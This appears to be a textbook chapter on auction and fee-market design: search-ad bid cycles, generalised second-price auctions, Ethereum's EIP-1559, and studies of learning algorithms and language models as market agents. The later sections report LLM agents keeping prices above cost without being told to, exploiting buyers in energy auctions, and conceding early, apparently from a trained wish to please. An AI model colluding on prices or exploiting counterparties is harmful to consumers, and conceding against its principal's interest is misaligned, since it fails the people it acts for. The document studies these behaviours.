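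### Bids that never settled

The early search auctions gave advertisers little chance to reach an equilibrium, though players with so much experience might be expected to reach one if the rules allow it. Most applicants go through a match only once or twice, but search advertisers can change their bids many times a day and see the results at once.

Overture, which Yahoo later bought, ranked ads by bid and charged advertisers their own bid for each click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give an example with two advertisers who value a click at $0.60 and $0.80. If the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top spot with $0.61. The first can no longer profit from the top spot, so it drops to the minimum bid of $0.05, which still secures second place. The second then needs to bid only $0.06. The first bids $0.07, and they outbid each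 other by a cent at a time until the price reaches $0.61 and collapses again.

Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained all the bids for 1,000 leading keywords between June 2002 and June 2003 and found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords, most of the time. Software that adjusted bids automatically made it worse. While two advertisers cycled, the one who valued the top spot more held it only about half the time. Cycling can also reduce revenue. If the two advertisers were competing for a single spot, the price would average about $0.33 over a cycle, whereas a second-price auction with honest bids would yield $0.60.

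Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated Overture's revenue under the VCG mechanism to find out what it had lost. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, revenue would have been 7% to 9% higher, but across all keywords the ratio of VCG revenue to actual revenue averaged 0.66. They consider the keywords with more bidders more relevant because the number of bidders was growing.

The estimate depends on advertisers' true values, which nobody observed. Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value, but an advertiser has no reason to bid far above its rivals, so its value may be much higher. They also assumed that advertisers would bid honestly under VCG. The bidding records are therefore strong evidence that prices cycled, but much weaker evidence of what another auction would have earned.

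### The generalised second-price auction

In 2002 Google introduced the *generalised second-price auction* for advertising spots, and Yahoo later adopted it. Each advertiser pays the next-highest bid instead of its own, so an advertiser at the top no longer has to lower its bid to save money. With a single spot this is Vickrey's auction, but with several spots bidding one's true value is no longer a dominant strategy.

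Suppose the top spot gets 100 clicks a day and the second gets 78, about the ratio Edelman and Ostrovsky used. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $8 to B and $2 to C. If everyone bids honestly, A gets the top spot at $8 a click and makes a daily profit of $200. By bidding $5 instead, A would get the second spot at $2 a click and make $624.

The auction has many Nash equilibria, including these:

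| A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | Top ad | Price of a top click | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $2.50 | $2 | A | $2.50 | $406 |
| $9 | $3.32 | $2 | A | $3.32 | $488 |
| $9 | $3.76 | $2 | A | $3.76 | $532 |
| $3 | $5 | $2 | B | $3 | $456 |

In the last row, advertiser A values clicks most but is in second place. A would have to pay $5 a click for the top spot, and is better off paying $2 for the second.

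Edelman, Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz, and separately Hal Varian, proposed narrowing the possibilities to equilibria in which no advertiser would want to swap places with the one above and pay that advertiser's current price. In the first row B would want to swap, and B can raise A's price by bidding more, without paying more itself. In the last row A would want to swap. If C bids its value, the only equilibria that remain have A on top at a price between $3.32 and $3.76. The lowest of these prices is what A would pay under VCG, and the same holds in general. So if advertisers reach an equilibrium of this kind, the seller earns at least as much as under VCG with honest bids.

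Field data suggest that bids in keyword auctions often didn't settle. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the ads for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for almost two weeks in 2005. The median time that an ad stayed on top was only 14 minutes on each site, although Travelocity held the top spot for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. The value of a click is unlikely to change every 14 minutes, so advertisers were probably still reacting to one another. Edelman and Ostrovsky could not see the bids, however, or rule out technical causes. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, which uses detailed bidding records from two search engines, concludes that price cycles can occur in both first-price and second-price keyword auctions.

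First-price rules have since returned in display advertising, where Google adopted them for its ad exchange in 2019. Bidders there compete for one ad space at a time and can't watch a standing list of rival bids. Google's search auction has also become more complicated than the model. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, a US federal judge found that Google had raised prices by adjusting the auction. One adjustment sometimes swapped the top two ads at random when they were close, which gave the leader a reason to bid more. Advertisers who don't know about such changes can't work out their best bids, and economists who study only the published rules may analyse the wrong game.

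### A price that adjusts itself

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers maintain together. It adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and space in each block is limited. Users originally bid for space and paid what they bid, so they had to guess how much to offer. If a VCG or second-price auction replaced this system, whoever assembles a block could insert fake transactions to push up the price, as Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*.

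Since August 2021, a formula known as EIP-1559 has set the price. Every user pays a *base fee* for each unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. The system destroys this money, so the block's producer can't profit from raising the fee and receives only a small tip. If *b* is the current base fee, *g* the gas used in the current block and *T* the target, which is half of a block's capacity, the next base fee is

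*b* × (1 + (1/8) × (*g* − *T*)/*T*).

A full block raises the fee by one eighth, an empty block lowers it by one eighth, and a block at the target leaves it unchanged.

Whether the fee settles depends on the *elasticity* of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the fee rises by 1%. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems*, show that near the right price, each block multiplies the error in the fee by 1 minus one eighth of the elasticity:

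| Elasticity | Error is multiplied by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.975 | the fee approaches the right level slowly |
| 8 | 0 | the fee is right after one block |
| 12 | −0.5 | the fee overshoots, by less each time |
| 20 | −1.5 | the fee overshoots by more each time |

The limit is an elasticity of 16. The last two rows show the same pattern as the number-naming game in which each player replied to the other's last choice. Above the limit, the errors don't grow forever, because once the fee is high enough to empty the blocks, it falls again.

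Demand is very elastic when users value transactions almost equally. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, a block holds 1,000 transactions, 3,000 users arrive for each block, and their values are evenly spaced between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would attract the target of 500. But a fee of 220 fills the block and a fee of 230 empties it, so changing the fee by one eighth can skip every fee in between. Blocks then swing between full and empty forever. For any fixed adjustment rate, some distribution of values makes the fee *chaotic*, meaning roughly that tiny differences in the starting fee lead to very different paths.

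Average use still stays close to the target. A fee of 100 that rises by one eighth after a full block and then falls by one eighth after an empty one ends at 98.4, because the fall is calculated from the higher fee. So full blocks must be slightly more common than empty ones to keep the fee from drifting down. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that average use can exceed the target by at most 6.27%, even if the fee never settles.

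### What the block data show

Every Ethereum block is public, so researchers can check these predictions directly. In *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues found that the rule met its goals on average in its first month, but with intense, chaotic behaviour in the short term. Leonardos and colleagues later measured average use at 2.9% above the target. The excess fell to 2.0% after September 2022, when Ethereum began adding blocks at regular intervals instead of random ones. Wu reports in *Demand Model with Elasticities for Ethereum State, Data, and Execution* that blocks used an average of 30.37 million units of gas between February and May 2026, 1.2% above the target of 30 million.

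All three figures are within the theoretical limit, but they don't show that the fee itself is chaotic. Any variation in block size pushes average use above the target, whether the adjustment rule causes it or users arrive unevenly. The drop in 2022 suggests that irregular timing may have accounted for part of the excess.

Knowing the elasticity would help settle the matter, but estimates differ enormously. Zhou and colleagues cite a range from 9.09 to 16.29, with a preferred value of 12.45, and conclude that Ethereum is stable, although the top of the range is just over the limit. Wu estimates only 0.12 to 0.20, which would make the fee very stable but mean it took roughly five to ten minutes to halve an error. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (Anchuri and Mamageishvili, 2026) finds an elasticity of just 0.006 for 2025, but it holds the number of transactions fixed, so this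 figure leaves out users who respond to a high fee by sending fewer.

The disagreement may be partly due to different time scales. Wu compares average use over several weeks before and after Ethereum increased its capacity. A user who waits ten minutes for a lower fee hardly affects such an average but does affect the next block. The stability condition depends on the response from one block to the next.

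Another difficulty is that nobody knows what demand would have been at a different price. The fee rises because people want more space, so a simple comparison of fees and use can suggest that high fees encourage use. Anchuri and Mamageishvili found this pattern in 17 million hourly observations of accounts on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Wu's capacity increases reduce the problem but don't remove it. When capacity rose by 20% in February 2025, the typical fee fell by 88%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.09. After a 25% increase in July, it fell by 59%, which implies 0.25. If demand weakened in February for some other reason, the first estimate is too low.

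### Choosing how fast the fee should move

Many other blockchains, including Arbitrum, Base and Avalanche, have adopted similar rules, and their designers have to choose how quickly the base fee adjusts. If it adjusts too slowly, the old auction returns. Moonbeam's adjustment rate is about one thirtieth of Ethereum's. Zhou and colleagues compared the busiest tenth of blocks on each network during one day in 2025. The correlation between the base fee and the total price, including a typical tip, was 0.97 on Ethereum but 0.004 on Moonbeam, because Moonbeam's base fee barely moved and users competed through tips instead.

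The best rate also depends on what the designer wants to limit. The fee must respond quickly if a burst of traffic could make computers fall behind, but the growth of stored data matters only over months. In *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*, Berger, Felten and Fritsch (2026) avoid estimating demand by calculating the lowest total fee that users could pay to exceed a usage limit over a period such as 30 days. For a rule with one target and a minimum fee, the cheapest plan is usually to send nothing until the fee reaches its minimum, then use exactly the target to keep it there, and fill every block at the end. The designer can choose the target and the rate so that even this plan is too expensive.

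Fast adjustment is riskier when blockchains are linked. In networks such as Cosmos, a transaction can start on one chain and reach another several blocks later, so the second chain's fee reacts to demand based on an old price. Zhou and colleagues derive the limit for a chain whose entire demand arrives late. At Ethereum's adjustment rate, a delay of five blocks lowers the highest safe elasticity from 16 to about 2.3. In their simulations, one unstable chain could also destabilize others that would be stable on their own.

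Zhou and colleagues calculate that two Cosmos chains, Cosmos Hub and Osmosis, already use rates above their safe limits. Neither has shown the predicted swings, but demand on both chains rarely stays above the target, so their records are not evidence of how the rule would perform under heavy use.

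## Language models and learning algorithms as players

Overture's advertisers used software that adjusted their bids automatically, which made the price cycles worse. Auction theorems assume that players pursue a known payoff and reach an equilibrium, but a program may do neither. Economists first studied such bidders using *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another.

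In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz had learning algorithms bid against each other many times. In second-price auctions, the algorithms learned to bid competitively. In first-price auctions, they settled on bids below the object's value, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. The best reply to a low bid in a first-price auction is to bid only one step higher, so after experimenting, the algorithms could return to low bids together. Bids became more competitive when the algorithms were also told the lowest bid that would have won. Google started giving bidders this information when it moved to first-price auctions.

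Price competition between shops has the same structure in reverse. If two sellers offer identical goods, the one with the lower price gets the customers and is paid that price. In a single round, the equilibrium price is close to cost. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination for ten million rounds. One of them, UCB, favours prices whose payoff is still uncertain, and when two copies of it competed, prices stayed near the permitted maximum. But 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended close to cost. So the low bids of Q-learners don't show that learning algorithms in general avoid competition.

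Theory explains part of the difference. In every correlated equilibrium of this pricing game, each seller earns at most the margin of a single price step, so learners that approach correlated equilibrium can't keep prices high. Algorithms with a weaker regret guarantee may approach a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, and some of these equilibria have high prices.

### Prices set by language models

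Bichler and colleagues also tested language models in this market. When two models each received the raw list of recent prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every round, they kept prices well above cost. Two models that instead received a summary of past results, chose the probability of charging each price, and kept those probabilities for 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. When a model given raw prices competed against one given only summaries, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to stay just below it, so both prices remained above cost.

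The two arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that visible rival prices were the cause, but it does show that a regulator can't predict prices from the model and its instructions alone. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) found a similar problem in repeated double auctions for electricity. When every trader was a language model, the sellers gradually pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium by exploiting buyers' poor alternatives.

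### A strategy for the wrong auction

Zhu and colleagues tested whether four older language models would find the dominant strategy in a second-price auction. Three bidders took part in each auction, with values between $0 and $49. The average difference between bid and value was:

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
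| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

This clock never showed rivals quitting, but the models still gained most of its benefit, whereas the people in Berlin needed to see rivals quit to do so.

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and these plans suggest why the sealed bids were too low. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions, 68% of second-price auctions and 60% of third-price auctions, where the equilibrium bid is above value. On average it bid 82% to 88% of its value under all three rules. Kagel and Levin's students, by contrast, moved their bids in the right direction when the rules changed.

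The bidder who values the object most can still win when bidders bid below their values. If everyone bids 88% of their value, the highest-value bidder wins and the seller loses 12% of the price. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 VCG-style auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its other bids were usually close to its value. The allocation was efficient in all 60 auctions.

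### Explaining why honesty is safe

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the text that accompanied the rules. They ran the same test on deferred acceptance, with four students who each ranked four schools. One text explained that honesty is safe because, in the auction, a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price, and, in deferred acceptance, a rejection by one school only moves the application to the next. Other texts asked the models to think harder.

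| Added text | Average bid minus value | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| none | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| the possible outcomes, laid out | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| think one rejection ahead | not tested | 7.8% |
| think two rejections ahead | not tested | 5.1% |
| what will the others do? | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| what do the others expect of you? | −$3.47 | 9.1% |

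Both mechanisms are strategy-proof for these players, so prompts to think about the other players could only give the models reasons to depart from honesty. Gemma did worst, with its ranking errors rising from 2.6% to 14.3% under the last prompt. The improvements in bidding are less certain than they look in the table, because they narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the twenty texts that Zhu and colleagues tried.

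The models' written plans were a poor guide to their bids. None of the 600 plans written after the safety text repeated its main point, yet the bids improved. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. A designer who wants to know whether an explanation given to the models works therefore has to measure the bids.

More capable models had little room to improve, as the bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by only $0.03 on average. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same auction as one where the other bids set each bidder's "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's bids were off by an average of $8.70. It often derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction instead, which is two thirds of a bidder's value when there are three bidders. Gemini 2.5 Flash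 was off by an average of $2.24 under this wording, while the two GPT-5 models still bid correctly.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

If language models made the same mistakes as people, a designer could test new rules on them cheaply. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) compared five models with people in published experiments. People's bids differed from the theoretical bid by about 25% of the average theoretical bid in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price auctions.

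The models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. Most of the models that made errors in second-price auctions bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, like people, made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, and clocks reduced errors wherever there were enough data. Across five auction formats, the rank correlation between the size of GPT-4o's errors and people's was 0.60, so eight of the ten pairs of formats ranked in the same order for both.

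The other two models were less useful as substitutes for people. GPT-5 mini bid so close to equilibrium that it made hardly any errors to rank, so stronger play can make a model less useful for this purpose. The small model Llama-3-8B produced a reversed order. The human figures are also uncertain, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed the bids from published averages. Still, more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o cost less than $400, so a designer could use several models to choose which formats to test on people.

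### Free negotiation and matching rules

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, asked whether agents who can talk to each other need a mechanism. Five applicants, playing job seekers, students or parents, looked for partners among five other agents. In one version, they negotiated for up to 30 rounds, in pairs formed either at random or by the applicants' choice. In the other, applicants submitted rankings to one of five matching mechanisms. The models were GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

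Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials under every condition. Agents negotiating in random pairs never reached one in more than 60% of trials. Agents who could choose whom to talk to did better, reaching a stable matching almost every time in a few conditions but usually in less than 70% of trials. The mechanisms were more dependable even though every agent knew everyone's preferences and could have used that knowledge to negotiate.

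Hoshino and colleagues also compared the models' honesty with that of people in earlier experiments:

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The second mechanism reruns deferred acceptance after removing applications that displaced someone else without helping the applicant. This can give applicants better places, but it occasionally rewards lying, so theory suggests less honesty than under ordinary deferred acceptance. The models were less honest, as the theory suggests, but people were more honest. The comparison between models and people is fairly close in the first two rows, where both received the same instructions and preferences, but the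 instructions differed in the third.

Top trading cycles didn't fit this pattern. In its school-choice version, students can trade their priority at one school for a place at another, and ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy. Yet Gemini's rate of honest ranking was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which isn't strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 generally did the opposite. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the complicated rules or tried to be too clever, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

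Another possible explanation is that the models recognised some procedures from textbooks, since they sometimes named a mechanism and its dominant strategy although the instructions mentioned neither. If so, they might be less honest under a new mechanism than under deferred acceptance, even with an equally good proof that honesty is the best strategy. GPT-5.2 was also less honest in the role of a job seeker than in that of a student or parent, although the rules and rankings were identical.

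Under Boston's old school-choice rule, which rewarded lying, the models often misreported their preferences, and those that did usually got an equal or better place. Misreporting under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism often left them worse off.

### When more information prevents trade

Every agent in those matching markets knew everyone's preferences. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what the agents knew and kept the rules fixed. In their double auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price, once. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough. The agents knew either the order of the others' values and costs or the exact figures. The share of the possible gains they achieved fell in these five of the ten models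 tested:

| Model | Order only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With exact figures, sellers asked for more above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and it costs the seller 30. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for 80 while the buyer offers 40, and they don't trade. Both naming the same price would be a Nash equilibrium for any price between 30 and 90. The agents had no way to agree on one, and a wider range left more room for the ask to exceed the bid. This fits the results in markets with wide margins, where exact information reduced the number of trades for nine models and left it unchanged for the tenth.

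In a simpler game, one agent made a single offer that the other could accept or refuse. Subgame perfection predicts that the agent making the offer takes nearly everything, because the other gains nothing by refusing. With exact information, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it, counting only completed deals. People often refuse such unequal offers, so mechanisms that rely on subgame perfection might work better with some language models than they have with people. With six messages instead of two, the split was much more even, although the first agent still made the last offer. GPT-5.1 sellers then got 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second.

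More information helped when the difficulty was finding a good deal. In negotiations over ten kinds of goods, which allowed many possible exchanges, nine of the ten models achieved larger total gains when given exact information than when given only rankings.

### Selling a task from agent to agent

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions to organise work among agents. Each agent buys a partly finished task, does one step and auctions it to the next agent. The last agent collects a reward. If the market works, the price of unfinished work reflects what it will eventually earn, so no central planner has to decide who does what.

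Suppose the final step costs $0.01 and earns $1. The unfinished task is worth $0.99 to an agent who can complete it. If only one agent can, that agent offers almost nothing, so the previous agent can't recover the cost of its own step and drops out. That may leave an earlier seller with only one buyer too, so the failure spreads back along the chain. A second-price auction doesn't help, because a lone bidder pays nothing. The platform could pay sellers the highest bid and charge buyers the second-highest, but at one point in the test that required a subsidy of $0.88 on a task worth $1.

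Gemp and colleagues restored the market by adding competitors with slightly different costs. With four agents for each step, all the bidding algorithms they tested succeeded. They then built a market for answering questions from news, medical journals and other sources. This market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same small model. A controller using a larger model reached 78.8%, at about ten times the total cost.

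The result depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. Under the same first-price rules, switching the agents to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered the success rate from 73.4% to 40%. PPO compares each profit with the recent average. When competition increases, an agent has to raise its bid, but a higher bid that still loses earns less than average, so the agent learns to bid lower. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

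### Whose payoff the agent pursues

A mechanism designer needs to know what the players want, and an AI agent's goal can be defined in several ways. In Gemp and colleagues' market, a small network learns to bid from the agent's profits, while the language model that performs the tasks stays fixed. Erdogan and colleagues instructed each agent to maximise its own gains. An agent that acts for a customer is supposed to pursue the customer's interests, which its training and instructions may both fail to capture.

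Language models can depart from the best strategy even in simple tasks. Honest bidding in a second-price auction is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, but when Zhu and colleagues told older models to be risk-averse, the models' average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making deal in 8.9% of the sessions where it knew only its own value or cost. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models may concede too early because they are trained to please people.

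A flawed agent can also give its own user a reason to lie. An agent that bids optimally for whatever value its user states acts like the mediator in the proof of the revelation principle, so the user should state their true value. But suppose the agent always bids 88% of the stated value in a second-price auction. A user who values the object at $44 should then claim $50, so that the agent bids $44. The auction is still strategy-proof, but the user has to know how the agent errs to choose the best value to state. Economists have extended the revelation principle to AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know.

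### Mediators for AI agents

Omer Madmon and Moshe Tennenholtz argue for mediators between AI agents. In Tennenholtz's earlier work with Monderer, a *mediator* is a trusted party that can act for any player who asks it to, but can't change the rules, pay anyone or force anyone to take part.

Suppose two agents can each share data or withhold it. Both get 3 if they share and 1 if they withhold. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Withholding is dominant, so they end up with 1 each. Now add a mediator that shares for both agents if both hand over the decision, but withholds if only one does. One agent's payoffs are:

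| | The other uses the mediator | The other withholds | The other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mediator | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Withhold | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Share | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Using the mediator is never worse for an agent than the alternatives, and if both agents use it, each gets 3. Both agents withholding is still a Nash equilibrium, but withholding is weakly dominated. The mediator's promise must be credible, and the outcome is good only for the agents who use it. For example, two sellers could use the same arrangement to keep prices high.

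Erdogan and colleagues tested a different kind of mediator. It proposed exchanges that would maximise total gains, and the agents could refuse them. With exact information about both sides, it came close to the best possible result, whereas agents who negotiated directly in the same markets did better with rankings alone. But the researchers gave this mediator the true values. If a mediator had to ask the agents for their values, they could have a reason to lie, as with Myerson's two traders.
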